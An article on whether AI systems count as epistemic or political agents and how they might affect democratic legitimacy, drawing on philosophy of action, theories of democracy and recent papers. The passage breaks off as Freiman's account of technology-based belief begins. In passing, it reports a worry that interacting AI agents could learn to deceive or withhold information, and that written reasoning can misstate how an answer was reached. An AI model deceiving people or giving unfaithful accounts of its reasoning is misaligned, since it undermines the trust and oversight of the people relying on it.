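# Is AI a political or epistemic agent, and can it threaten democracy?

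## What agency and democratic legitimacy mean in this debate

The claim that AI threatens democracy has become common since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, and political scientists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about nearly every part of it. Democracy is a way of making collective decisions in which the participants are equals at some essential stage, as when every adult has one vote; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry uses a similar definition. The claim combines three separate questions. The first is whether an AI system is an epistemic agent, roughly a knower or a source of knowledge in its own right. The second is whether it is a political agent, something that takes part in politics as citizens and officials do. The third is whether the threat to democracy depends on AI being either kind of agent.

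Something can threaten democracy without being an agent, just as a flood can threaten a town. Nobody argues with a river or blames it, but the town still builds a barrier. A hostile neighbour is a different sort of threat, because a neighbour has plans, reacts to the barrier and owes the town an explanation. Calling AI a threat therefore doesn't settle whether it is an agent. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is more like the river, more like the neighbour, or a tool in the neighbour's hands.

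### Origins of the debate

A technology can be political without being an agent. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued against the view that technology is neutral and only its use matters. According to Risse (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, Winner distinguished two ways in which a device can be political. Some devices help to fix patterns of power but leave the designers a choice. A road network, for example, can connect poor districts to workplaces or cut them off. Other devices come with a particular pattern of power, as nuclear energy does with the industrial, scientific and military elites who provide and protect it. Risse places AI in the first group and says it can greatly strengthen democracy if people make the right efforts.

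With the internet, the discussion moved from power towards knowledge. Krzanowski and Polak, in *The Internet as an Epistemic Agent (EA)*, called the whole internet an epistemic agent because it shapes people's beliefs and worldviews. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jungherr (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, drew on Winner again and sorted AI's possible effects into four levels: individual self-rule, equality between groups, elections as an institution, and the competition between democracies and autocracies. Jungherr set general-purpose AI aside as largely imaginary. That judgement now looks wrong, but the four levels do not depend on it. Chatbots also brought machines into the medium of democratic politics, since, as Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) point out in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, candidates, lobbyists, legislators and citizens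 all do their political work through language. Once machines could converse about politics, it was easy to start describing them as participants.

### A ladder of agency

People who call AI an agent and people who deny it often mean different things by "agent." The main meanings can be roughly ordered from least to most demanding.

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference. Agency in this sense is virtually everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, because things that enter into causal relationships act on one another. The French sociologist Bruno Latour based actor-network theory, a method for tracing how people and objects jointly bring about an outcome, on a similar idea. Its basic unit is the "actant", which Simply Psychology's *Latour's Actor Network Theory* defines as anything that makes a difference in a situation,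 whether a person, a law or a piece of software. In a dialogue in Latour (2005), *Reassembling the social*, one speaker says that tools are never mere tools because "they always modify the goals you had in mind", and that this is what "actor" means.

Risse applies the idea to ancient Athens. The Athenians chose men for their Council, juries and committees with the help of a slotted stone slab, the kleroterion. They timed speeches with a water clock, and jurors voted with bronze disks. Without such objects, Athenian democracy would have worked differently or not at all. At this level, AI is plainly an agent, and so is the stone slab. This counts against describing democracy as a pure exchange of ideas between people, but it gives no reason to treat a chatbot differently from a ballot box. The case for the internet as an epistemic agent also belongs at this level, to the extent that it rests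 on the internet's influence over belief.

One rung up, an agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals in light of how it represents the world. This is the core philosophical sense of the word. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency of this kind as a matter of degree and list seven capacities that contribute to it:

- representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours open to one
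- having goals and directing resources towards them
- attaching expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning over time and monitoring the plan
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened
- doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed response to a stimulus and hardly anything else on the list. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand in a current might trace the same path, but the larva uses information and its own resources to get somewhere. Chai and Railton put a robot vacuum cleaner in the same modest range of agency if it learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up.

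Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes, set a different minimum for agency. They count bacteria as minimal agents, even though bacteria may represent nothing, because bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves alive through their metabolism. The robot vacuum cleaner fails that test, and so does every AI system, however well it plans. The ladder is therefore a convenience, and a system can rank fairly high on it while lacking what some philosophers regard as the basis of agency.

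The most demanding kind of agency is intentional action for which one can answer. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s shaped the modern philosophy of action, explained action through intention and tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under another description, turning on the light. On the causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work, an action is intentional when suitable mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. Davidson gave an example in which they cause the result in the wrong way. A climber intends to get rid of the weight of a man on his rope by loosening his hold, but the intention so unnerves him that his hands slip, and he gets what he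 intended without having acted.

Being answerable for an action takes more than doing it intentionally. A person who can answer for an action can recognise the reason for it as her own, defend it, or admit that it was a bad one. Harry Frankfurt argued that this kind of reflection distinguishes persons from other agents, because persons have desires about which of their desires should move them. Alfred Mele has defended the causal theory of action against the complaint that it misses such things, arguing that it was only meant to explain intentional action, not what is special about human beings. If Mele is right, showing that a machine acts intentionally would not settle whether it can answer for what it does.

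Whether an AI system could act intentionally depends on an old dispute about minds. Instrumentalists, who follow Daniel Dennett, attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour, and they have no obvious reason to exclude machines. Realists require internal states that really represent the world, so for them the answer is far from obvious. Davidson reserved beliefs and desires for human beings because he thought these attitudes required linguistic competence. That criterion once easily excluded machines, but applying it now requires arguing about what linguistic competence is. Some critics of this vocabulary prefer to study how people ascribe agency to machines and how that affects whom they blame.

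### Epistemic and political agency

Epistemic agency in the narrow sense is control over forming, questioning and revising one's own beliefs. How much of this control people have is disputed. They can clearly influence their beliefs indirectly, by looking for evidence or listening to opponents. It is much more doubtful that they can believe something simply by deciding to, since beliefs are supposed to reflect how things are. A resident of the river town who thinks the flood risk is exaggerated, but changes her mind after reading the engineers' report, has exercised epistemic agency in a modest, indirect way. Coeckelbergh (2025) uses the narrow sense in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, which examines what AI does to people's control over their beliefs and leaves aside whether AI has such control.

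In the broad sense, epistemic agency is the ability to pursue a goal by changing what others know or how knowledge is produced. An engineer who publishes a new flood map exercises it, as does a newspaper editor who requires readers' letters to give sources. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this broad sense to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, taking the distinction between the narrow and broad senses from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch.

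Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, define epistemic agency as a capacity to take responsibility for one's own beliefs and similar mental states, and for what one contributes to the wider epistemic environment. Being able to change what people know is a weaker form of agency than being able to take responsibility for those changes. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it is an epistemic agent, because only one of them includes responsibility in the definition.

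Political agency is the capacity for intentional political action or political judgment, such as voting, campaigning, governing, or working out what one's community ought to do. It differs from political patiency, which is having interests of one's own that give one a claim to be considered in political decisions. This is much narrower than the sense of "patient" in the philosophy of action, which covers anything that something else acts upon. An infant who lives by the river has a claim to be considered when the town decides about its barrier, but she forms no judgment on the matter, so she is a political patient and not yet a political agent. One can also imagine a machine that makes competent political judgments but has nothing of its own at stake in them. Whether such a machine would count as a political agent is controversial.

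### Language models and AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is a system that produces language in reply to a prompt. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text, and in the process it stores a great deal of information about the world in its numerical parameters. They then train it further to make its replies more useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on LLMs. By itself, an LLM keeps no memory from one prompt to the next and cannot initiate anything.

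An AI agent is an LLM surrounded by software, called scaffolding, that lets it carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a campaign group in the river town uses one to write to every household about the barrier. The group is the principal, the party the agent acts for. Perceptual scaffolding gives the LLM the group's instructions, the council's minutes and the residents' replies. The LLM responds with text, some of which is a command, for instance to search a public register or send an email. Action scaffolding passes the command to a program that executes it. The result becomes new input for the LLM, and the cycle repeats. Cognitive scaffolding handles the rest, which includes remembering which households have replied, breaking the job into stages and checking each draft before it goes out.

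Such a system can be autonomous to different degrees, and in two ways that are easy to confuse. Task-autonomy is the ability to complete a given task without direct human instruction or oversight. An AI agent that writes and sends four thousand letters overnight has it. Role-autonomy is the ability to fill a whole human role, which includes choosing the tasks. The same agent would need role-autonomy to replace the campaign manager, who decided that letters were worth sending and might decide next week that the group should drop the barrier and press for better drainage. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. They add that agency doesn't require this arrangement, since animals and humans revise their ends as well as their means. The distinction matters for political agency because deciding what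 to campaign for is much more central to politics than delivering leaflets.

"AI agent" is an industry term, and a product called one may not be an agent in the philosophical sense. The letter-writing system plausibly belongs on the middle rung, because it keeps track of its situation, pursues a goal and changes its plan when something goes wrong. The case for an LLM on its own is weaker. Nothing in how either is built shows that it can answer for what it does.

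### Three accounts of democratic legitimacy

Whether AI threatens democracy also depends on what democratic legitimacy means. It is the rightful claim of a government or decision to be accepted because of how the people governed took part in it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" purely descriptively, for people's belief that their rulers have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) entry separates this from the normative question of whether the authority is justified. Both matter here, and they can differ, since voters may lose faith in an honest election or keep it in a rigged one. Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, which helps explain how the losers of a fair vote can be bound by a result they think is wrong.

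To see what gives a decision this standing, suppose the river town has 10,000 voters and holds a referendum on whether to raise local taxes for the flood barrier. The barrier wins narrowly.

On a procedural account, the result of a vote binds the losers because everyone had an equal say. Voters need to know only that a vote is taking place, whether they are eligible, what the options are, and where and by when to vote. They do not need to understand the issue being decided. Those who want to be counted must turn out, and officials must count each vote once. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin would also be fair to everyone, so fairness alone cannot explain why the result is binding. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, and others reply that only democracy keeps some citizens from being subordinate to the decisions of others. If the procedural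 account is right, AI does damage by keeping people from the polls or misinforming them about the rules. A wrong polling date from a chatbot does the same damage as one from a person or a printing error.

A deliberative account also requires residents to exchange reasons in public before they vote. The farmer downstream explains that the barrier will push water onto his fields, a tenant asks who will really pay the tax, and the barrier's supporters have to reply. Citizens therefore need to know their own reasons and at least the main reasons on the other side, and they need to speak, listen and be ready to change their minds. Deliberative democrats disagree about how much the quality of the outcome matters. Some think any outcome of a fair discussion is legitimate, while Jürgen Habermas thinks deliberation legitimates decisions only because citizens can expect its results to be of reasonable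 quality.

Whether AI is an agent matters for deliberation. If an AI agent wrote half the letters in the local paper, it is unclear whether the residents who answered them were exchanging reasons with anyone. People who offer a reason in a debate are ordinarily committed to it and can withdraw it when they hear a better one, which requires the highest level of agency. Someone defending the AI's participation might reply that an argument can be good regardless of who produced it, which is a disagreement about what deliberation is for.

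On an epistemic account, the referendum has its authority because votes like it tend to produce good decisions. Whether the decision is good depends on whether the barrier will protect the town at a bearable cost, not on how people voted. The best-known argument for this account is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, that each votes sincerely for the option they think is correct, and that the votes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

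If each of the town's *n* voters is right with probability *p*, the expected number of correct votes is *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the expected number is 5,100 and the standard deviation is about 50. The majority is wrong only if the count falls about two standard deviations or more below the expected number. So although each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right with a probability of about 97.7 per cent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy gives 99.97 per cent for this example, which is too high.)

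This result is fragile. By the same arithmetic, if each voter's chance of being right falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. If every voter instead copies a single source that is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 51 per cent of the time, no matter how many people vote. A chatbot that the whole town consults could do this second kind of harm without being biased.

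This account therefore requires citizens to be competent, sincere and independent in their judgment, and critics doubt that any real electorate meets these demands. There is a good deal of evidence that citizens of large democracies know little about politics and often reason towards conclusions that suit their political identity. Jungherr adds that people seem to rely on informational shortcuts and social ties. Any effect AI has is therefore on an electorate that already falls short of the account's ideal. Defenders of the epistemic account have weaker versions of the theorem, as well as other arguments. Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse crowd can solve problems better than a uniform set of experts. John Dewey thought that experts need ordinary people to tell them what the problems are, just as the residents of the river town know which streets flood first.

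Cristina Lafont objects to treating voting as a way to find the correct answer. If that is its point, citizens ought to defer once an expert has found the answer, and democracy no longer gives each citizen equal authority and a justification for decisions, which is what made it distinctive. The same worry applies to a machine that gives better answers than the voters. Estlund tries to preserve both good decisions and justification to citizens. He holds that a legitimate procedure must do better than chance and be about the best available at reaching good decisions, in terms that all qualified points of view can accept.

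### Epistemic, material and foundational effects

Summerfield and colleagues divide AI's effects on democracy into three classes and find both opportunities and dangers in each. One class, epistemic effects, concerns citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and policies. On election day in Taiwan in 2024, for example, a fabricated video appeared to show a former rival endorsing one of the candidates. The researchers found little evidence that such fabrications had materially affected the outcome of any election, and they give as much space to how chatbots might check facts or help opponents find common ground. Epistemic effects bear most directly on deliberative and epistemic legitimacy.

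Material effects are effects on how democracy is run, including voter rolls, polling and the work of officials. They matter for the equal say that a procedural account requires. Before the 2024 primary election in New Hampshire, voters received automated calls in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. In Georgia and elsewhere, activists have used a tool called EagleAI to challenge voters' registrations in bulk on thin evidence. In both cases people chose the targets and the software needed only to make a difference, which is the lowest level of agency. Material effects can also benefit citizens, as when chatbots help them learn their rights and deal with a bureaucracy.

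Foundational effects are slower and more diffuse changes to the principles democracy rests on and its chances of flourishing. Summerfield and colleagues include among them the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies or in the state, the spread of surveillance, and the loss of accountability when a policy fails and it is unclear whether a person or a machine made the decision. They also see a chance for governments to hear from far more citizens than any assembly could. The question of agency matters most for accountability, because voters can remove a minister who made a bad decision but have no comparable way to remove a system that the minister blames for it.

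## The view that AI systems are epistemic agents

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research make the most developed case for counting AI systems as epistemic agents. Their company builds such systems. They start from goal-directed action, the middle level of agency. On their account, an epistemic agent pursues its goals by causing epistemic change in itself or in the world around it.

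The narrow sense of epistemic agency requires the change to happen inside the agent, so a machine would need beliefs of its own to question and revise. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine has them, and Marchal and colleagues leave that dispute open. They argue that ethics and safety should focus on how these systems affect people and each other, which researchers can study without first settling whether machines have beliefs. They therefore choose the broad sense and define an "epistemic AI agent" as one that can autonomously pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes the epistemic environment outside itself. Epistemic goals are aims related to knowledge, understanding and truth, such as acquiring information or avoiding error.

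A system has to meet both conditions. The internet, which Krzanowski and Polak called an epistemic agent, shapes what nearly everyone believes, but it has no goals. An AI agent that researches a question overnight and then deletes its notes has a goal, but it doesn't influence what anyone believes.

### A worked example

Suppose a civic group in the river town sets up an AI agent and tells it to keep voters accurately informed about the flood barrier until polling day. The AI agent reads the ballot measure, the engineers' report and the council's budget. The cost is $4 million in the report but $4.6 million in the budget, so it looks for the reason and finds that the budget includes compensation for the farmers downstream. It publishes a summary with both figures and the explanation, then corrects the page a week later when the council revises its estimate, all without anyone in the group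 reading the text before it goes online.

This system meets the definition. Its goal is an accurate account of the measure, and it pursued that goal partly by raising the question of why the two figures differed, which nobody had given it. It also shapes the epistemic environment, because residents read the page and chatbots that search the web repeat its figures to residents who have never seen it.

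Now suppose the group's secretary reads and approves every draft. The published text might be identical, but the human input is now sustained, and the system is closer to a research assistant. Epistemic agency in this sense therefore depends partly on how people deploy a system, so the same software could have it in one deployment and lack it in another. Marchal and colleagues partly allow for this, since they treat autonomy as a matter of degree that varies by role.

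The definition is harder to apply if the group instead tells the AI agent to win the vote for the barrier. The system still changes people's beliefs in pursuit of a goal, but winning is not an aim to do with knowledge or truth, so a strict reading of the definition excludes it. Yet Marchal and colleagues include influencers among their epistemic AI agents, and describe one that spreads a worldview "seeded" by a human through thousands of personalised interactions. That example fits only if any aim of changing beliefs counts as epistemic. This looser reading suits politics, where much communication is meant to win, but it drops the connection with truth that is supposed to make such systems worth trusting.

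### Justified outputs without understanding

That connection comes from reliabilism, a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a heron on the riverbank is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has no idea how vision works. Marchal and colleagues extend this to machines, arguing that an AI system's output can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands what truth is or intends to tell it. They combine reliabilism with functionalism, which identifies mental states and capacities by what they do, whatever they are made of. For a functionalist, a system that reliably weighs evidence and corrects its mistakes is a careful inquirer because it does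 what careful inquirers do.

Goldman's theory was about beliefs, however, and an output is not a belief. A resident who reads the thermometer outside the town hall is justified in thinking that it is freezing, but nobody thinks the thermometer has a justified belief. Reliabilism alone shows only that people can be justified in relying on a machine. The claim that the machine is itself an inquirer has to come from functionalism. That claim is much more plausible for the AI agent in the example than for the thermometer, because the agent noticed a conflict in its evidence and responded to it.

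Whether the system counts as reliable also depends on which process is being assessed. Suppose the summary contains 40 factual claims, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole summary is free of error is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. The system is then excellent as a source of single claims but only mediocre at producing error-free summaries. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the relevant process the generality problem, and it also arises for reliabilism about people. A voter who wants only the polling date can rely on the system far more safely than one who accepts its whole account of the barrier.

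### How well existing systems fit

Marchal and colleagues write in their abstract that LLMs "increasingly function as epistemic agents", but most of their argument concerns systems they expect developers to build. Their best evidence from existing products is the "deep research" agent, which takes a question, searches over many steps and writes a report. Such systems compare findings across sources, assess their own intermediate reasoning, and change their plan or backtrack when they find a conflict. This looks like pursuing an epistemic goal over a long task, since the question stays fixed while the system revises how it tries to answer it. Marchal and colleagues also cite AI tutors, peer reviewers and scientists as signs that people already delegate producing and checking knowledge to AI.

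Marchal and colleagues concede, though, that today's AI agents are not explicitly truth-seeking. These systems do not independently look for evidence against their own conclusions, and they pursue accuracy mainly because they are rewarded for it. An agent might check that a citation exists, for example, because its output has to pass a test of factuality. This need not disqualify them, since a journalist who checks facts only to keep her job is still checking facts. The motive makes a difference when accuracy is no longer what gets rewarded. Marchal and colleagues expect that to happen among interacting AI agents, which might learn that deceiving or withholding information is the best way to reach their goals. They add that AI agents generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback. That point is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on a 2023 study and an AI agent with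 web access gets outside feedback all the time.

### Roles, risks and tests of trust

Marchal and colleagues list the roles that epistemic AI agents could fill: scientist, historian, journalist or forecaster, archivist, educator, cultural creator, companion, influencer, and even epistemologist, reflecting on the limits of knowledge. The archivist is the least obvious of these roles and perhaps the best argument for the broad sense of epistemic agency. Without making any statements, a system that files the council's records and decides which of them stay easy to find could affect how the next generation judges the barrier.

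Marchal and colleagues warn that this influence could lead to cognitive deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. They think curiosity could suffer too, because people get less practice in noticing what they don't know when a system solves problems before anyone has put them into words. They also warn of "epistemic drift", which they never define. The closest thing in their argument is a feedback loop in which an AI agent picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media and reports it as news, and other AI systems absorb the report and spread it further. Several AI agents might also produce content that looks like independent confirmation when it isn't. Even without falsehoods, people who rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. That would weaken the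 independence between voters that Condorcet's theorem depends on.

The list also includes benefits. An AI agent could check a lawyer's advice for conflicts of interest, or argue the minority's case in a group whose members agree too easily.

To get the benefits without the harms, Marchal and colleagues propose that an epistemic AI agent should have to pass three tests of trustworthiness:

- **Competence.** The system should tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse, and it should carry new information through to whatever depends on it. If the barrier's cost goes up, the summary's estimate of the tax should change as well.
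- **Falsifiability.** It should be able to show which sources it used and how it weighed them when they conflicted, and to state what would make its conclusion wrong. The explanation has to be faithful, and the step-by-step reasoning that models now write out is sometimes a plausible story about an answer they had already reached.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** It should be truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise its views. Only conduct counts here, in keeping with the functionalist approach, and the system's inner states don't matter.

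The paper proposes these tests but does not apply them to any system. They assess whether an epistemic agent deserves trust, not whether something is an epistemic agent. A dogmatic and incompetent AI agent could fail all three and still meet the definition.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

The philosopher Rico Hauswald asks when people should defer to machines. Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone whose superior knowledge or ability lets them inform others through testimony. As Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald concluded in 2025 that this definition is too narrow because people also defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. Hauswald instead defines an authority on a proposition as anything that indicates its truth strongly enough that one ought to adopt the attitude it points to. In this sense, both an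 experienced hydrologist and a forecasting system could be authorities on next week's river level.

Bell objects that Hauswald would have to call a tree's rings an authority on its age, because they indicate it very well, and that this reduces authority to mere reliability. Bell would rather keep the existing concept of authority and reason about AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers. A voter choosing between two chatbots that disagree could then ask how often each has been right, what might bias it, and whether other sources agree, as she would with two experts.

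Hauswald could accept that tree rings are authorities, since nothing in the definition implies that an authority is an agent. But then the argument does little to show that AI systems are epistemic agents. Tree rings meet Hauswald's definition without having goals, and a badly unreliable AI agent could meet Marchal and colleagues' definition without having authority. Some philosophers reject machine authority at an earlier step. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate predictions are enough to give an AI system genuine expertise.

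People's deference to chatbots doesn't settle whether AI systems are epistemic agents either. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people constantly rely on calculators, maps and clocks but do not usually treat them as epistemic authorities. They do defer to chatbots, and the paper treats anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things, as central to explaining why. If so, their deference depends partly on how human a chatbot seems, which is a poor guide to how often it is right.

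### Does the definition win by stipulation?

A sceptic will say that Marchal and colleagues reach their conclusion by removing from the definition of "epistemic agent" everything that a machine might lack, including belief, understanding and the responsibility that Gunn and Lynch required. If the definition is that easy to satisfy, it may also cover systems that nobody would call agents.

A newspaper's recommendation system, which chooses the articles each reader sees, shapes the epistemic environment and runs for months with no editor involved. Its goal, typically clicks or subscriptions, keeps it from counting as an epistemic agent. If the publisher started rewarding it for readers' scores on a weekly news quiz, it would have an epistemic goal, with almost no change to its code. A traditional search engine comes even closer to qualifying, since it helps people find information and answers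 millions of queries without human help.

The natural reply is that autonomy means more than running unattended. The AI agent in the river town chose its own intermediate questions, planned how to answer them and changed the plan based on what it found. Chai and Railton list these capacities among others, and the recommendation system has few of them. It learns which articles work but never tries to find out why two figures differ.

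This reply separates AI agents from older tools, but not sharply, since a search engine that uses an LLM to run several searches and write up the answer lies somewhere in between. The reply also attributes no more than task-autonomy to the AI agent, because the civic group chose the subject and the purpose. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, instead bases the distinction on whether people treat an LLM's contributions as carrying independent weight, which makes agency depend even more on the people around the system.

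A stipulated definition is still useful if it separates things that call for different treatment, and this one does. One can ask the AI agent what evidence would change its summary, then check whether that evidence does change it. The recommendation system reaches no conclusion that could be tested this way. However, the definition cannot show that the AI agent knows anything about the barrier.

### The claim that language models really know things

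The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans. They take no position on consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) singles them out for the breadth of their claim, since most people in this debate defend or deny one mental capacity at a time. Marchal and colleagues mistakenly cite *Going Whole Hog* among works denying that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do.

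Their argument begins with the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then connect this ability to other mental capacities. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals can reason. Someone who accepts the observation and these connections must also accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions, goals and the ability to reason.

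Cappelen and Dever insist that this is not functionalism. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of knowledge, not that knowledge consists in answering questions. This weakens the objection from John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. If the thought experiment works, it refutes the view that understanding consists in behaving the right way. But it shows only that the evidence Cappelen and Dever rely on could mislead, which is true of all evidence. The sceptic still has to identify what the man lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

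Cappelen and Dever also go beyond reliabilism. ChatGPT gives reasons when asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, and they deny that these are merely "the brute output of a reliable mechanism". Its knowledge that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia is harder to explain, because it has no obvious reasons to give. They suggest that the model has evidence in the form of its trained inclination to continue a text in a certain way, much as a native speaker who can't state a grammatical rule has evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical because it sounds wrong. They call this account a toy model and allow that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

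They argue that ChatGPT aims at truth by comparing training with natural selection. The heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so were preserved. Similarly, training preserves settings that reproduce text by people who were mostly trying to say true things. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that the standard for LLM output is plausibility, not truth, to which they reply that humans are also biased and careless. That reply is inadequate because, by their own account, training rewards resemblance to what people wrote. If most people write falsehoods about a subject, as can happen in politics, training would favour those falsehoods.

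The opening observation is the step most open to objection. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, with a success rate they would put well above 99 per cent, and that hundreds of millions of people take ChatGPT to understand them. But people acquired this skill in a world where only human beings could hold a conversation, and developers train LLMs on human conversation. The number of users adds little support if they are all disposed to make the same mistake. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned responses, never fooled people for long. But people saw through ELIZA because it conversed badly, so its failure is weak evidence about how people judge systems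 that converse well.

Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that LLMs have beliefs, narrow epistemic agency also requires control over them. A model that believes something because its training inclines it to say so has exercised no control. Their better example is that ChatGPT admits its mistake and changes its answer when a user points out that it has attributed a book to the wrong philosopher. An LLM without memory loses the correction when the conversation ends, but an AI agent that stores what it learns can keep it, as the one in the river town kept the revised cost of the barrier. Such agents are the best candidates for narrow epistemic agency, provided that what they store and revise counts as belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute over that question to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more capable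 models may not settle it.

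## The view that AI systems are sources of belief but not knowers

Many philosophers think AI systems are more like thermometers or tree rings than like human experts. People can learn from a thermometer or a tree ring, but neither knows anything. These philosophers can accept that an AI agent changes what thousands of voters believe about the flood barrier, as Marchal and colleagues' definition requires, and still deny that it knows anything about the barrier or tells anyone about it.

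Four arguments support this denial. They have different premises, so a system could escape one of them and still fall to another.

### Understanding, intention, testimony and tools

Wang (2021) argues that AI lacks human-like understanding. Coeckelbergh points out that if epistemic agency requires such understanding, AI cannot be an epistemic agent. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) gives a reason to think that AI does lack it. Chatbots learn from their training to imitate human thinking very well, but imitating it is not the same as doing it. Pritchard infers that chatbots have no beliefs either. A system that doesn't understand the sentence "the barrier will cost $4.6 million" cannot believe that it is true or false, so a chatbot that gives the wrong figure is not lying.

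Inferring a lack of understanding from imitation is weak as it stands, because children also learn to talk partly by imitating people who already can, and nobody concludes that they never understand what they say. Pritchard needs to explain what imitation leaves out. Hila (2025), in *The epistemological consequences of llms*, suggests one candidate, reflective knowledge, which involves grasping what justifies one's belief. According to Hila, LLMs lack this and only pass on knowledge that people have already justified.

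Swanepoel (2021), as Coeckelbergh reports, makes a more sweeping argument, linking agency to intentional action and doubting that AI is an agent of any kind. A dog that digs up a bone plausibly acts intentionally without human-like understanding, and we can imagine a machine that understands everything but never does anything of its own accord. So evidence that AI understands would not answer her argument. Her argument also needs a theory of intention that excludes machines, and an instrumentalist theory like Dennett's would not exclude them.

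A different argument starts from testimony, the act of telling someone something. On the standard view, a testifier intends to inform her hearer, is answerable for the truth of what she says, and is someone the hearer can trust. Elizabeth Fricker therefore called automated train announcements "fake testimony" in 2015. Marchal and colleagues cite her 2025 paper on human and AI testimony among works that deny that AI has human-like communicative intentions. Fricker thinks passengers can still learn from the announcements. Freiman and Miller (2020) report in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that, for her, what matters to the passenger is whether the announcement relays something known.

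Freiman and Miller illustrate accountability with an argument they attribute to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for it in general, but only Sam is responsible for the belief that her temperature is 38.2°C. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she gives him her personal assurance, and he can complain to her if he finds the door locked.

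Freiman and Miller reply that people sometimes only carry messages. A constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is, so he sends a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. The answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way, and only the wife vouches for her health. This shows that a testifier need not vouch for the content of a message. But each messenger is still answerable for passing it on accurately, and no one can hold a chatbot answerable even for that.

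Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They say that machines give "quasi-testimony" when their designers make them produce language that closely resembles human testimony and conforms to a similar norm of accuracy. A spoken gate announcement at an airport and the date stamp on a photograph both qualify, but a heart trace doesn't, because it is not language. People can then have normative expectations of the machine, which Freiman and Miller call "quasi-trust" to distinguish them from mere predictions that the machine will be right.

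The philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that AI is an epistemic technology because people build it for inquiry, it works on content such as data and propositions, and it performs operations such as analysis and prediction. A hammer has none of these features, and a microscope has only some. This would explain why an AI system can seem like a knower without being one. The other arguments identify a capacity that machines lack, whereas Alvarado's offers a rival explanation of what machines do. That explanation succeeds only if an instrument for inquiry could do everything that AI systems do.

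### Freiman's technology-based belief

If a chatbot is neither a witness nor a simple instrument, the beliefs people get from it need a separate category. In 2023 Ori Freiman proposed calling them technology-based beliefs. Suppose the campaign for the barrier relies on the claim that the river rose above three metres last winter, the highest level the old wall can hold back. A resident could come to believe this in three ways.

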